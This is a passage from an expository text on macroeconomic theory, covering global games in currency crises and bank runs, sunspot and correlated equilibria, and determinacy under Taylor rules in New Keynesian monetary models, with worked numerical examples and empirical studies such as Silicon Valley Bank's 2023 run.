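Morris and Shin made a mistake at this stage, though it doesn't affect the uniqueness result. They wrote that when errors are very small, a speculator at the threshold thinks the peg is equally likely to fall or survive. That is true only if half the speculators must sell to break the peg. In general, the chance of a fall is 1 minus the share required. Frank Heinemann published the correction in 2000, and it reverses their policy conclusion that the amount of money speculators control hardly matters when their information is precise. With more money, a smaller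 share of them can break the peg, which raises the threshold. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended the uniqueness result to a broader class of probability distributions and showed that it holds even if speculators can react to sunspots, which are random signals unconnected with the economy.

### The probability of a bank run

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, applied the method to Diamond and Dybvig's bank model. In their version, the probability that the long-term investment fails depends on the state of the economy, which each depositor observes with a small private error.

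Bank runs were harder to analyze than currency crises because the argument above relies on selling becoming more attractive the more others sell. In Diamond's example, withdrawing is most attractive when 78 others withdraw and the bank has just run out of money. Beyond that point, waiting pays nothing, and more withdrawals only lower each depositor's chance of being paid. Goldstein and Pauzner proved that there is a unique equilibrium even if the incentive to withdraw grows with the number of withdrawals only while waiting is still the better choice. They also had to assume that nobody runs in extremely good times, for example because an outside investor would buy the bank. Without this assumption there are again several equilibria, and they need further criteria to choose between them.

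When errors are very small, a depositor at the threshold regards every number of withdrawals from 25 to 100 as equally likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that depositors care only about their average payment. If Diamond's bank promises 1 for early withdrawal, they run when the investment's chance of success is below 50%, which is when cashing it in is the better use of the money. The threshold rises to 66% if the bank promises 1.05, 80% if it promises 1.10, and 95% if it promises 1.15.

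At 1.28, a depositor at the threshold would expect 1.24 from running and 0.89 from waiting, even if the investment were certain to succeed. So the contract that is best when nobody expects a run would cause one in all but extremely good times. Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that a bank should promise less than Diamond and Dybvig's ideal amount. If very bad states are rare enough, it should still promise more than 1 and accept that some runs will occur. Elamin, in *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment*, replies that the best contract in their setting has a different form and might not be prone to runs at all.

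### Public information and market prices

In these models, people learn about the economy only from private signals. Real speculators also read official statistics and watch prices, and they know that everyone else does too. Christian Hellwig showed in 2002 that multiple equilibria return if public information is precise enough relative to private information.

In the usual version of the currency game with normally distributed errors, the number of equilibria depends on the precision of public and private information, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. There is a single equilibrium, whatever the public signal, if and only if public precision divided by the square root of private precision is at most √(2π), or about 2.5. For example, if private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the public signal's error must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.2. A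 public signal as accurate as the private ones would then be too accurate to guarantee a single equilibrium, because people would rely on it heavily and know that others were doing the same, which is close to common knowledge.

This complicates Morris and Shin's advice that governments should calm markets with prominent announcements. They thought the American rescue package for Mexico worked more because it was public than because it was large. But if an announcement makes it common knowledge that a currency is in the ripe zone, both equilibria remain possible. To rule out an attack, the announcement has to show that the currency is strong enough to be outside that zone, or make it strong enough.

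Angeletos and Werning's *Crises and Prices* (2006) raised a more serious difficulty. Traders buy and sell on their private information, so market prices reveal some of it to everyone. In their model, the standard deviation of the error in the price is proportional to the square of the standard deviation of private errors. Halving the private errors therefore multiplies the precision of the price by 16 but only doubles the square root of private precision. The ratio of the two rises eightfold, and it eventually passes 2.5 as private information improves. Morris and Shin found a single equilibrium however small the private errors, but when everyone can see the price, small private errors bring several equilibria back.

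Slightly imperfect information therefore does not guarantee a single equilibrium. Whether there is one depends on where people get their information, which may differ across banks and currencies.

### Panics and weak fundamentals

Economists have long disagreed about whether actual crises were panics, which would not have happened if people had stayed calm, or responses to trouble that was coming anyway. Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, judged that the crises of the 1990s were weaker evidence of panic than some researchers claimed, and that the two kinds of crisis are very hard to tell apart. Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo combine both explanations in a model of joint banking and currency crises, where government guarantees to the foreign creditors of domestic banks make a crisis inevitable and beliefs determine when it comes.

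The history of bank runs is also hard to interpret. An essay from the Cato Institute argues that Diamond and Dybvig's theory is based more on myths about American banking than on its history. It cites Barrie Wigmore's view that in 1933 people were running on the dollar. They expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue it once he took office and wanted gold, so they emptied accounts at banks they considered perfectly sound. On this view, the 1933 bank run was largely a currency crisis, though it still depended on expectations.

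The broadest evidence on banks comes from Correia, Luck and Verner's *Failing Banks* (2026), which covers most American commercial banks since the 1860s. Failing banks typically had mounting losses and relied increasingly on expensive funding, and simple figures from their published accounts predicted failure well. Before deposit insurance, failures often involved runs, but those runs mostly hit weak banks.

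Runs can be predictable and still be panics. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, runs also happen only when the economy is weak enough, yet many of the banks would have survived if depositors had waited. The amount recovered from failed banks' assets is better evidence of whether the banks were insolvent before the run. Correia and colleagues find that this amount was usually low and conclude that most of the banks were already insolvent. That conclusion depends on how much value the closures themselves destroyed, and in Diamond and Dybvig's model early liquidation destroys half.

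On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits. They had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Insurance covered only a small part of its deposits, but on 12 March the US government guaranteed all of them, along with those of Signature Bank. Silicon Valley Bank had made large losses on bonds as interest rates rose, but so had many other banks. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, estimated that higher rates had cut the market value of American banks' assets by about 10% on average. They argued that such losses expose a bank to a self-fulfilling run if enough of its deposits are uninsured, because it may survive if depositors stay but not if they leave.

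In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner used records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered a run in March 2023, far more than failed. Large depositors drove the runs, and weak banks were more likely to have one. But many equally weak banks had none, and the banks that had runs were disproportionately publicly traded. They take this as evidence that coordination mattered. The pattern is also what one would expect from Angeletos and Werning's argument, since a falling share price is a signal that all depositors can see and know that others see. However, listed banks may differ from unlisted ones in other ways, such as having more large corporate depositors, who can move their money within hours.

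## Sunspot equilibria

Economists call a signal a sunspot if it has no effect on resources, tastes or technology and moves outcomes only because people expect it to. A falling share price can set off a bank run, but depositors also learn something about the bank from it. Diamond and Dybvig thought that a signal unrelated to the bank's health could also set off a run if depositors expected each other to act on it.

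*Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) gives the standard definitions. Uncertainty is intrinsic if it concerns the economy's fundamentals, meaning what people own, what they want and what they can produce. A frost that may kill the crop is an example. All other uncertainty, such as a coin toss on television, is extrinsic. The term "sunspot" for extrinsic uncertainty is a joke about William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who tried to explain business cycles by the cycle of spots on the sun. Jevons thought the spots affected harvests, which would make them intrinsic.

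The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *They called it a sunspot* traces the idea of sunspot equilibria to the mid-1970s, when David Cass and Karl Shell were looking for cases in which expansionary monetary policy could help an economy. Almost as an aside, they added a random variable to their model to represent arbitrary beliefs, and found that it greatly enlarged the set of rational expectations equilibria. Few people were interested when they presented this in 1977. Their colleague Costas Azariadis at first thought the result was a fluke and that rational expectations would surely rule it out.

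Shell's 1977 paper describes an economy of overlapping generations, in which new people keep arriving and trade with older ones. Shell (2007) explains in *Sunspot Equilibrium* that a range of initial price levels was consistent with equilibrium in that model, and that he used this freedom to build an equilibrium in which the price level responded to sunspots. Azariadis's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (1981) gave examples in which people also choose how much to work and the fluctuations never die out.

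### When sunspots can matter

These early models had several unusual features, so it was unclear which of them allowed sunspots to affect outcomes. Cass and Shell therefore studied a much simpler economy, with two goods, two states of the world ("sunspots" and "no sunspots") and a finite number of people. They proved that sunspots can't affect what anyone consumes if people are risk-averse, agree on the probabilities, and can all trade in a full set of markets, including markets for insurance against the sunspot.

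An example with two people and one good shows why. Ann and Bob each own 10 sacks of grain, whether a fair coin lands heads or tails. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which Ann ate 14 sacks after heads and 6 after tails, while Bob ate 6 after heads and 14 after tails. The total is always 20, so they could instead eat 10 each in both cases. Each would eat the same amount on average, and because both dislike risk, both would prefer this. But a competitive equilibrium with full markets leaves no change that would make everyone better off, so the original allocation can't be an equilibrium.

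The argument fails if people don't mind risk, because the gamble then doesn't make them worse off. It also fails if they disagree about the coin's odds. If Ann thinks heads is more likely than Bob does, they will bet on it, and their consumption will depend on the toss.

Cass and Shell were more interested in people who agree on the probabilities but can't all trade. In their model, an older generation trades securities that pay out according to the sunspot, then the sunspot appears, and then a younger generation is born and trades goods with the older one. Sunspots can affect the outcome because the younger generation is born too late to insure against them. If nobody can trade the securities, a sunspot equilibrium exists exactly when the economy has at least two ordinary equilibria, so that the sunspot can determine which one occurs. But when the older generation can trade them, a sunspot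 equilibrium can exist even if there is only one ordinary equilibrium. Cass and Shell constructed an example with two older people and one younger person. The two older people's trades in securities make each of them richer in a different state. This makes the prices of goods differ between the states, which in turn makes the trades worthwhile.

Whether such an equilibrium is efficient depends on whether a planner treats a young person born in one state as the same person who would have been born in the other. If so, the planner averages over the two states and concludes that insurance could have made people better off. Cass and Shell imagine someone born in the bad state who rejects this reasoning because it doesn't help him that he would have done well in the good state. If the planner treats the two as different people, the equilibrium is efficient.

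Woodford (1987), in *Three Questions about Sunspot Equilibria as an Explanation of Economic Fluctuations*, argues that financial firms could not profit by selling the insurance missing from Azariadis's model. People would need insurance against being born at a bad time, and markets that open only to the living would leave all of Azariadis's equilibria in place. Azariadis had a different explanation for why firms would not remove sunspots: if they sold the missing insurance, people could coordinate on some other random variable that nobody insures. Woodford thought this unsatisfactory, because if a variable is prominent enough for everyone to watch, someone could also open a market in it.

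Sunspots can also arise without restricted participation. Shell lists missing markets, an infinite horizon and imperfect competition as separate sources, though none of them guarantees that sunspots will matter. For example, a few well-chosen options can sometimes prevent sunspot effects in an economy with many missing markets. Sunspots can also make people better off. When a good is indivisible, a lottery for it may be better for everyone than any fixed allocation, and a sunspot can serve as the lottery.

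### A coin toss between two equilibria

Economists use "sunspot" for several mechanisms. The simplest is a public random signal that selects between equilibria that exist without it. In Diamond's bank, for example, either 25 or 100 of the 100 depositors withdraw. Suppose all depositors see a light that turns red on one day in a hundred, and they expect a run only on red days. Then all 100 withdraw on red days and 25 withdraw on other days, so their expectations are always correct.

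In the bank-run model, people who knew that a run was coming would not deposit, so there would be no bank to run on. Shell reports that he and James Peck proved that runs can still occur in equilibrium if they depend on a sunspot. When the probability of the signal is small, the best contract for depositors allows some risk of a run, and when it is large, the best contract prevents runs. Because this probability affects the contract the bank offers before anyone sees the signal, the full equilibrium is not simply a random choice between two others, although the withdrawals are once the contract is set.

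### Fluctuations around a single steady state

Sunspots can also cause fluctuations in a model with only one steady state, if today's value depends strongly enough on what people expect for tomorrow. Let x(t) be the distance of some variable from its steady state at time t, and let E stand for the expectation people form at time t. The model is

x(t) = βE[x(t+1)],

where β is the feedback coefficient from expectations about tomorrow. The steady state is x = 0, and it is the only constant solution unless β = 1.

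β can be negative in an economy where people work when young, save their wages as money and spend it when old. Here x is the purchasing power of money, measured from its usual level. If the young expect money to buy more next year, they may need less of it and so work less. Fewer goods are then on sale for the same amount of money, so money buys less this year.

Now suppose everyone watches a signal that is either A or B. From A it stays at A with probability p and otherwise moves to B. From B it stays at B with probability q and otherwise moves to A. If x takes the value a whenever the signal is A and b whenever it is B, correct expectations require

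a = β[pa + (1 − p)b]

b = β[(1 − q)a + qb].

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

a − b = β(p + q − 1)(a − b).

If a and b are equal, the signal has no effect and both must be zero. If they differ, we can divide by a − b, which leaves β(p + q − 1) = 1, or

p + q = 1 + 1/β.

The two probabilities of staying in the same state must therefore sum to 1 + 1/β. Evans and Honkapohja (2001), in *Expectational Stability of Resonant Frequency Sunspot Equilibria*, call this the resonant frequency condition, because only signals that switch at the right rate can sustain the fluctuation. Substituting this condition into the first line gives (1 − p)b = −(1 − q)a, so the two values have opposite signs and average zero in the long run.

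Take β = −2. The probabilities must sum to 1/2, so let both be 0.25, and try a = 1 and b = −1.

- When the signal is A, the expected value for tomorrow is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5. Multiplying by −2 gives 1, which is a.
- When the signal is B, the expected value for tomorrow is 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5. Multiplying by −2 gives −1, which is b.

Each value is right because people expect the other to be likely tomorrow. Neither could last by itself, because if everyone were certain x would be 1 tomorrow, it would be −2 today. The bank is different, since a run and a quiet day are each an equilibrium without the light.

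A fair coin tossed every day would not work as the signal. The expected value for tomorrow would be the same after heads as after tails, so today's value would be the same too. The coin's probabilities of repeating heads and of repeating tails sum to 1. With β = 2, the signal's two probabilities of repeating must sum to 1.5, so it has to persist, and with β = −2 it has to switch often. Since two probabilities can't sum to less than 0 or more than 2, no signal works if β is between −1 and 1.

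There is a more general way to write the solutions. Let e(t+1) be the surprise in tomorrow's value, the difference between x(t+1) and what people expected. The model implies that they expected x(t)/β, so

x(t+1) = x(t)/β + e(t+1).

This is the autoregressive form, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the last one plus a shock. The shock can be anything unpredictable whose average is zero given what people know. *Representations and Sunspot Stability* (Evans and McGough, 2007) points out that every bounded solution has this form. If β is between −1 and 1, x explodes, as the earlier share price did when it started away from 60, unless x is always zero. If β is outside that range, the effects of past shocks fade and x stays bounded as long as the shocks do.

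The two-state solution is a special case. With β = −2 and x = 1, people expect −0.5. The surprise is then 1.5 with probability 0.25 or −0.5 with probability 0.75, which averages zero. (Evans and Honkapohja found that whether people could learn such an equilibrium may depend on which of the two forms they use to forecast.)

### Sentiments from private information

Benhabib, Wang and Wen (2012), in *Sentiments and Aggregate Demand Fluctuations*, obtain self-fulfilling fluctuations without multiple ordinary equilibria or an indeterminate steady state. Firms in their model must choose output before they know demand. Early orders and market research give each firm a signal that mixes demand for its own product with aggregate demand, and the firm can't separate the two.

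An example with numbers that fit their model shows how this works. All variables are percentage changes from normal. A firm wants to raise output by 1 for each rise of 1 in demand for its product, but to cut output by 2 for each rise of 1 in total output, because higher total output pushes up wages. Its signal is 0.2 times the change in demand for its product plus 0.8 times the change in total output. Suppose that demand for its product has a variance of 1, and that firms believe total output varies with sentiment and has a variance of 1/16.

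A firm's best response is to multiply its signal by the covariance of the signal with the firm's desired output, divided by the signal's variance. The covariance is 0.2 × 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.1, and the variance is 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 1/16 = 0.08. Firms therefore change output by 1.25 times their signal. If sentiment rises by 1, the average signal rises by 0.8, because changes in demand for individual products cancel out across firms. Average output then rises by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, as much as sentiment.

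In equilibrium, sentiment can have only this variance or zero. If sentiment varied less, firms would attribute more of the signal to their own demand and respond too strongly, and if it varied more, they would respond too weakly. When own demand makes up half of the signal or more, the response is never strong enough and total output stays constant. Private information adds an equilibrium here, whereas it leads to a single equilibrium in Morris and Shin's currency model.

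Benhabib and colleagues use "sentiment" for this particular mechanism. Other economists use the word more loosely, so a claim about sentiment-driven business cycles may refer to any of the mechanisms above.

### Sunspots and correlated equilibrium

Sunspot equilibria resemble an earlier idea from game theory, the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device gives each player a signal, and no player can gain by ignoring their signal if the others follow theirs. Traffic lights are the usual example.

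Two drivers meet at a crossing. If both yield, each gets 6. If one goes and the other yields, they get 7 and 2, and if both go, they crash and get 0. The game has two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other yields. Choosing between these equilibria by a public coin toss gives each driver 4.5 on average. A device could instead choose with equal probability among "both yield", "only the first goes" and "only the second goes", and tell each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by yielding. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, and gets 4 on average by obeying or 3.5 by going. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. No lottery over the game's ordinary equilibria, including the one in which drivers randomise independently, can give both drivers that much.

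The gain depends on the drivers having different information. Maskin and Tirole (1987), in *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots*, found that the same holds in a market economy where nobody trades securities. A signal that everyone sees can only determine which ordinary equilibrium occurs, but signals that are related but not identical can create new equilibria.

This seems to conflict with the two-state example, where everyone sees the same signal and a new equilibrium still appears. Maskin and Tirole resolve the conflict by comparing people at different dates. Those who work today know today's signal, but the value of their savings depends on how the next generation responds to tomorrow's signal. The two generations are therefore like players with imperfectly correlated signals, and Maskin and Tirole show that the lasting sunspot equilibria of a simple overlapping-generations model match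 the symmetric correlated equilibria of their own model. In the example with β = −2, the correlation between one day's signal and the next is −0.5, or 1/β, so the resonance condition gives the required correlation between successive signals.

Correlated and sunspot equilibria still differ when people can trade securities. Shell and Peck showed that, for one class of market games, every correlated equilibrium corresponds to a sunspot equilibrium, but not the reverse. This is because securities let people move income between states, which Aumann's device doesn't allow.

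### Which signal would people watch?

Nothing in the theory determines which signal people would use. Responding to a sunspot is sensible only if many others already respond to it in the same way, and people could choose from endless random variables. Woodford regards this as a serious difficulty. He showed that people who all track the same signal can come to respond to it by observing what happened after it in the past, without expecting the full pattern from the start. But this doesn't explain why they would all be tracking that signal.

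His preferred answer is that the signal may be a real shock with a very small effect, and probably isn't a pure sunspot. People have to watch such a shock anyway, and the self-fulfilling part is that they respond to it far too much. To show this in the two-state example, let the signal push x directly up by 0.01 in state A and down by 0.01 in state B, and let the probability of staying in each state be 0.255, just off the resonant value. If x depends only on the current signal, its size c must satisfy c = 0.01 + 0.98c, where 0.98 is −2 times the signal's correlation of −0.49. So c = 0.5, fifty times the direct effect. Shell cites work by Manuelli and Peck showing that sunspot equilibria can be seen as the limit of ordinary equilibria as real uncertainty shrinks to zero.

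This is a good answer where such a shock exists, but a weaker defence of pure sunspots, which still need some convention or accident to make one signal stand out. An experimenter can provide that signal in the laboratory, but no one has that role in an economy.

Some economists also object that a signal is unlikely to switch at exactly the resonant rate. In *Stable near-rational sunspot equilibria*, Evans and McGough (2019) reply that this exact requirement comes from approximating a curved model by a straight line. They assume that people forecast with the best available linear rule, and find that a curved model then has sunspot equilibria for a whole range of correlations. The signal therefore doesn't have to switch at one exact rate, though people's forecasts are slightly imperfect.

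Even if sunspot equilibria are unlikely, ignoring them can distort policy advice. Woodford gives an example in which slower money growth always looks better if one compares only steady states. But money growth that is too slow can make sunspot equilibria possible, and people may be worse off in one of those than in the steady state with faster money growth.

### From a finite list to an infinite family

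Once people have deposited, Diamond's bank has two equilibria. With a public signal, it has an equilibrium for every probability of a run between 0 and 1. In Heitzig's startup example, each of three forecasts would come true if announced, and an announcer could choose among them with any three probabilities that sum to 1. If the choice recurs, the probabilities can also depend on the date or on anything that has happened before. There are infinitely many such lotteries, but they all select among the original equilibria.

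Near an indeterminate steady state, sunspot equilibria can produce outcomes that are not themselves steady states. The only constant solution to x(t) = −2E[x(t+1)] is x = 0, but sunspot solutions can switch randomly between 1 and −1, 10 and −10, or any other multiple of these values. The probabilities of staying in each state can be any pair that sums to 1/2. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, for example, the values can be 2 and −3. Signals with more states give further solutions, and the autoregressive form allows a different solution for every bounded sequence of unpredictable shocks. In a nonlinear model the values can't be scaled up freely, but the range of workable correlations that Evans and McGough found still leaves infinitely many equilibria. All solutions of the linear model share a testable property: the expected value for tomorrow is always −1/2 times today's. The equation does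 not determine how large the fluctuations are or which signal drives them.

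## Determinacy and the Taylor principle in monetary models

A central bank can affect whether sunspot equilibria exist, because its response to inflation changes how strongly today's inflation depends on expected inflation. Central banks mostly work by setting a short-term interest rate. Economists describe how they set it with a Taylor rule, which makes the rate depend on inflation and often on output. *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules* (Cochrane, 2011) contains the simplest model with such a rule.

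Suppose the real interest rate, which is the return on a loan after expected inflation, is always r. Lenders then require a nominal rate of r plus the inflation they expect. Suppose also that the central bank aims for zero inflation and sets the nominal rate at r + φπ(t), where π(t) is inflation in period t and φ is the strength of its response. Both statements can hold only if

E[π(t+1)] = φπ(t).

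This is the equation x(t) = βE[x(t+1)] from the previous section, with β = 1/φ.

If φ = 1.5 and inflation is 1% now, people must expect 1.5% next period, 2.25% the period after and about 58% after ten periods. If inflation starts at −1%, deflation grows equally fast. Inflation stays bounded only if it starts at zero.

With φ = 0.8, inflation of 1% is followed by 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on toward zero. Inflation converges to zero from every other starting value too, so all these paths are bounded. Sunspots can also move inflation. By the resonance condition, a two-state signal can do this if its probabilities of staying in each state sum to 1 + φ, or 1.8. If both are 0.9, inflation can switch between 1% and −1%, since people in the high state expect 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × (−1%) = 0.8%, as the rule requires.

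Economists call a model determinate if it has exactly one path that doesn't explode, and indeterminate if it has many. The Taylor principle is the advice that a central bank should raise its interest rate by more than one percentage point for each percentage point rise in inflation.

In this one-equation model, the real interest rate never changes, and a stronger response to inflation makes any inflation grow faster. Central banks, by contrast, usually argue that raising rates reduces spending and so lowers inflation. Cochrane stresses that the rule in the model leaves a single bounded path by making all the others explode. A bank with φ = −1.5, which cuts its rate when inflation rises, also makes the model determinate, because inflation then swings ever more widely on every path but one.

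### The three-equation model and the counting rule

Central banks can affect real interest rates in the New Keynesian model, the standard framework for studying monetary policy, because firms in it change their prices only gradually. In its basic form, with every variable measured from its normal level and with shocks left out, the model is

y(t) = E[y(t+1)] − σ(i(t) − E[π(t+1)])

π(t) = βE[π(t+1)] + κy(t)

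i(t) = φπ × π(t) + φy × y(t).

Here y is output and i is the nominal interest rate. In the first equation, households spend less when the real rate is high, and σ measures how much less. The second describes firms, which raise prices when they expect inflation or when output is high. β is a discount factor slightly below 1, and κ measures the effect of output on inflation. The third is the Taylor rule, in which the interest rate responds to inflation with coefficient φπ and to output with coefficient φy.

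Let β = 0.99, κ = 0.1, σ = 1 and φy = 0, and suppose the bank responds weakly to inflation, with φπ = 0.8. For no outside reason, people come to expect a spell of inflation that starts one point above normal and fades by about 10% each period. The bank raises its rate by 0.8 points, but expected inflation has risen by 0.9 points, so the real rate falls by 0.1 points. The real rate stays below normal for as long as the inflation lasts, so households spend more and output rises by about 1.06%. With demand that high and further inflation expected, firms raise prices by the expected one point. If φπ were 1.5, the same expectations would raise the real rate by 0.6 points, spending would fall and the inflation would not appear.

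Blanchard and Kahn published the general test for determinacy in 1980. Output and inflation are both free to jump, because the past doesn't fix their current values. The model's equations have two roots, which are the factors by which particular combinations of output and inflation grow each period. A root larger than 1 in size is unstable, meaning that its combination explodes unless it starts at exactly zero. Each unstable root therefore imposes one condition on today's values if the path is to stay bounded. Two unstable roots determine both free variables, while only one leaves many bounded paths possible. Evans and McGough (2003), in *Monetary Policy, Indeterminacy and Learning*, call the case with one condition too few "order one" indeterminacy and the case with two too few "order two". If there are more unstable roots than free variables, no bounded path exists.

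When φy = 0, the roots λ solve

βλ² − (1 + β + σκ)λ + 1 + σκφπ = 0.

With φπ = 0.8 the roots are 1.21 and 0.90. Only one root is unstable and there are two free variables, so the model is indeterminate. The self-fulfilling inflation described above shrinks to 0.90 of its previous value each period. With φπ = 1.5 the roots are complex with size 1.08, so both are unstable and the model is determinate. At φπ = 1 one root is exactly 1.

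If the bank also responds to output, and neither response is negative, the model is determinate when

κ(φπ − 1) + (1 − β)φy > 0.

Output enters the condition because, by the second equation of the model, a permanent one-point rise in inflation would come with output higher by (1 − β)/κ. The bank would then raise its rate by φπ + φy(1 − β)/κ in total. The condition requires that total to exceed 1, which is the Taylor principle again. With φy = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, any φπ above 0.95 is enough. If prices respond less to output, with κ = 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.75, and the weak response of 0.8 would be enough. Determinacy therefore depends on how firms and households behave as well as on the central bank, so it is hard to judge from the bank's conduct alone.

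### The selection rule inside the software

Economists usually count roots with programs such as Dynare and gensys, which report a unique stable solution, indeterminacy or no stable solution. Okano reads all three messages as statements about the selection rule, here Blanchard and Kahn's. On this reading, "indeterminacy" means that the rule is too weak to leave only one path, and "no stable solution" means that it is too strict to leave any.

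Different programs produce the same answers to about eight decimal places. Okano attributes this to the programs applying the same rule to the same matrices. The agreement is good evidence that the programmers made no mistakes, but it isn't evidence that an economy would follow the path the programs all select.

He also distinguishes two remedies for indeterminacy. One is to keep the model and add a rule for choosing among equilibria, such as taking the path with the least variance, which amounts to setting all sunspots to zero. The other is to add an equation, such as one for government debt, which changes the model and therefore its set of equilibria. Neither remedy shows which equilibrium people would coordinate on.

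### American inflation before and after 1979

Inflation in the United States was high and volatile in the 1970s and fell after Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979. Clarida, Gali and Gertler (1998), in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, published in final form in 2000, estimated Taylor rules for the periods before and after his appointment. They found that the Federal Reserve's response to expected inflation was below one in the earlier period and above one in the later. Putting the earlier rule into a New Keynesian model made it indeterminate, so self-fulfilling expectations could have caused some of the instability of the 1970s. (Whether people could have learned to expect such an equilibrium is a further question, which Honkapohja and Mitra (2004) take up in *Are Non-Fundamental Equilibria Learnable in Models of Monetary Policy?*)

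That argument relies on one estimated equation and assumes the rest of the model. In *Testing for Indeterminacy*, Lubik and Schorfheide (2003) estimated all three equations together and tested whether determinacy or indeterminacy fit the data better. Such a test is possible because indeterminate models generally produce richer patterns over time. In their simplest example, shocks are uncorrelated over time, and so are outcomes if the economy is determinate, but outcomes can depend on their past values if it is indeterminate. Persistence that the rest of the model can't explain therefore counts as evidence of indeterminacy.

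Lubik and Schorfheide gave determinacy a prior probability of about 53%. In the version of their paper published in 2004, the data reduced this to almost zero for the years before Volcker and raised it to at least 98% for the years after 1982. For the whole period from 1979, the probability was between 38% and 69%, depending on their other assumptions, perhaps because the Federal Reserve was not really following an interest-rate rule while it was bringing inflation down.

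An economy can be indeterminate without having sunspots. Lubik and Schorfheide offer two accounts of the 1970s. In the first, there were no sunspots, but indeterminacy changed how the economy responded to ordinary shocks. In the second, sunspots moved inflation and interest rates a good deal but output only a little. The data slightly favour the first account. So even if the 1970s were indeterminate, arbitrary beliefs did not necessarily drive inflation.

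Their test may also mistake a missing part of the model for indeterminacy. For example, inflation may persist because some firms set prices by looking at past inflation, and in a model without such firms this persistence can look like indeterminacy. Lubik and Schorfheide checked this by comparing their model with a richer one that had such firms and was always determinate, and the data still favoured indeterminacy. But Castelnuovo and Fanelli (2011) note that other researchers have reached different conclusions about the same years using different models.

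*Testing for indeterminacy in U.S. monetary policy* (Mavroeidis, 2007) used statistical methods that remain valid when the data contain little information about the policy rule. The finding of a weak response before 1979 still held. For the later period, the range of responses consistent with the data was too wide to support any conclusion, which Mavroeidis says is to be expected if policy did respond strongly.

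A successful rule is hard to identify because it prevents the events that would reveal it. In the one-equation model, the bank might set its rate at r + 1.5π(t) + x(t), where x is everything else that affects its decision. If 80% of x carries over from each period to the next, the only bounded solution is π(t) = −x(t)/0.7. When x is 0.7, inflation is −1% and the interest rate is r − 1.5 + 0.7, or r − 0.8. An economist who compares interest rates with inflation will estimate a response of 0.8, although the true one is 1.5. Apart from new shocks, inflation also fades by 20% a period, exactly as it would if φ were 0.8, x were zero and sunspots caused all the surprises. No amount of data on inflation and interest rates could distinguish the two economies.

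Cochrane argues that the same problem affects the larger models, and that researchers have escaped it only by restricting the policy disturbance x. Clarida and colleagues assumed in their main estimates that there was no disturbance. Lubik and Schorfheide allowed one but assumed that it did not persist. Cochrane finds this implausible, since many commentators accuse the Federal Reserve of departing from the Taylor rule for years in the mid-2000s. The estimates show that interest rates moved differently with inflation after Volcker's appointment, but interpreting this as a move from indeterminacy to determinacy depends on assumptions about why central banks depart from their rules.

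### A second steady state at zero interest rates

Counting roots shows only what happens near one steady state. Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe pointed out in 2001 that a rule satisfying the Taylor principle near its target generally creates another steady state, because nominal interest rates can't fall much below zero when people can hold cash.

Suppose the real rate is 2%, and a central bank with a 2% inflation target sets its nominal rate at 4 + 1.5(π − 2), or at zero if this is negative. In the one-equation model without surprises, next period's inflation is the nominal rate minus 2. Inflation can therefore stay constant at either 2%, where the bank sets a rate of 4%, or −2%, where it sets a rate of zero.

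If inflation starts at 1%, it goes to 0.5%, −0.25%, −1.375% and −2%, where it stays. This path is bounded, so ruling out explosive paths doesn't exclude it. The usual test classifies the 2% steady state as determinate because it excludes any path that leaves the neighbourhood, even one that settles elsewhere. Near −2% the bank can't respond to inflation at all, and many paths lead there. A policy that is determinate near its target can therefore still lead to lasting deflation.

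If shocks recur, a New Keynesian model with a floor on interest rates may have no rational expectations equilibrium, even if the central bank follows the Taylor principle. Ascari and Mavroeidis found this in earlier work, which Ascari, Mavroeidis and McClung (2023) discuss in *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound*. It happens when bad shocks are large or persistent enough. When an equilibrium does exist, there is usually more than one. In this model, shocks can explain a spell at zero rates only if it is fairly short, yet Japan, the euro area and the United States have all had long ones. Ascari and colleagues show that a self-confirming outcome can still exist if people forecast with simple rules that omit some relevant factors.

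### Explosive inflation as an equilibrium

Cochrane's main objection is that no economic principle rules out the exploding paths. An earlier section set aside share prices that climb forever on a fixed dividend. That was justified because a household whose real wealth grew without limit would be better off spending some of it. This requirement for optimal behaviour, called a transversality condition, applies to real quantities. It doesn't exclude a hyperinflation in the one-equation model, where prices explode but consumption doesn't change. Markets still clear in every period, households are still content with their choices, and several countries have had hyperinflations. Cochrane concludes that a strong Taylor rule leaves inflation as indeterminate as a fixed interest rate does.

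Woodford defended the usual selection by arguing that the economy can't move onto an exploding path by accident. People would first have to expect inflation far from the target, and since the target is the only equilibrium nearby, they may well coordinate on it. Cochrane replies that such expectations seem far-fetched only because we don't believe the model. If people lived in an economy with a constant real rate and a central bank committed to raising its interest rate by more than any rise in inflation, whatever happened, they would have good reason to expect hyperinflation. It is also not obviously unreasonable to expect the slow decline from 1% inflation towards zero interest rates.

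Other economists have tried to rule out hyperinflation by adding a promise to stop it. Under one such plan, if inflation passed some high level, the government would stop prices from rising by fixing the value of money in terms of a commodity. But if markets clear throughout the inflation and its end, the whole episode is an equilibrium, so the promise doesn't rule it out.

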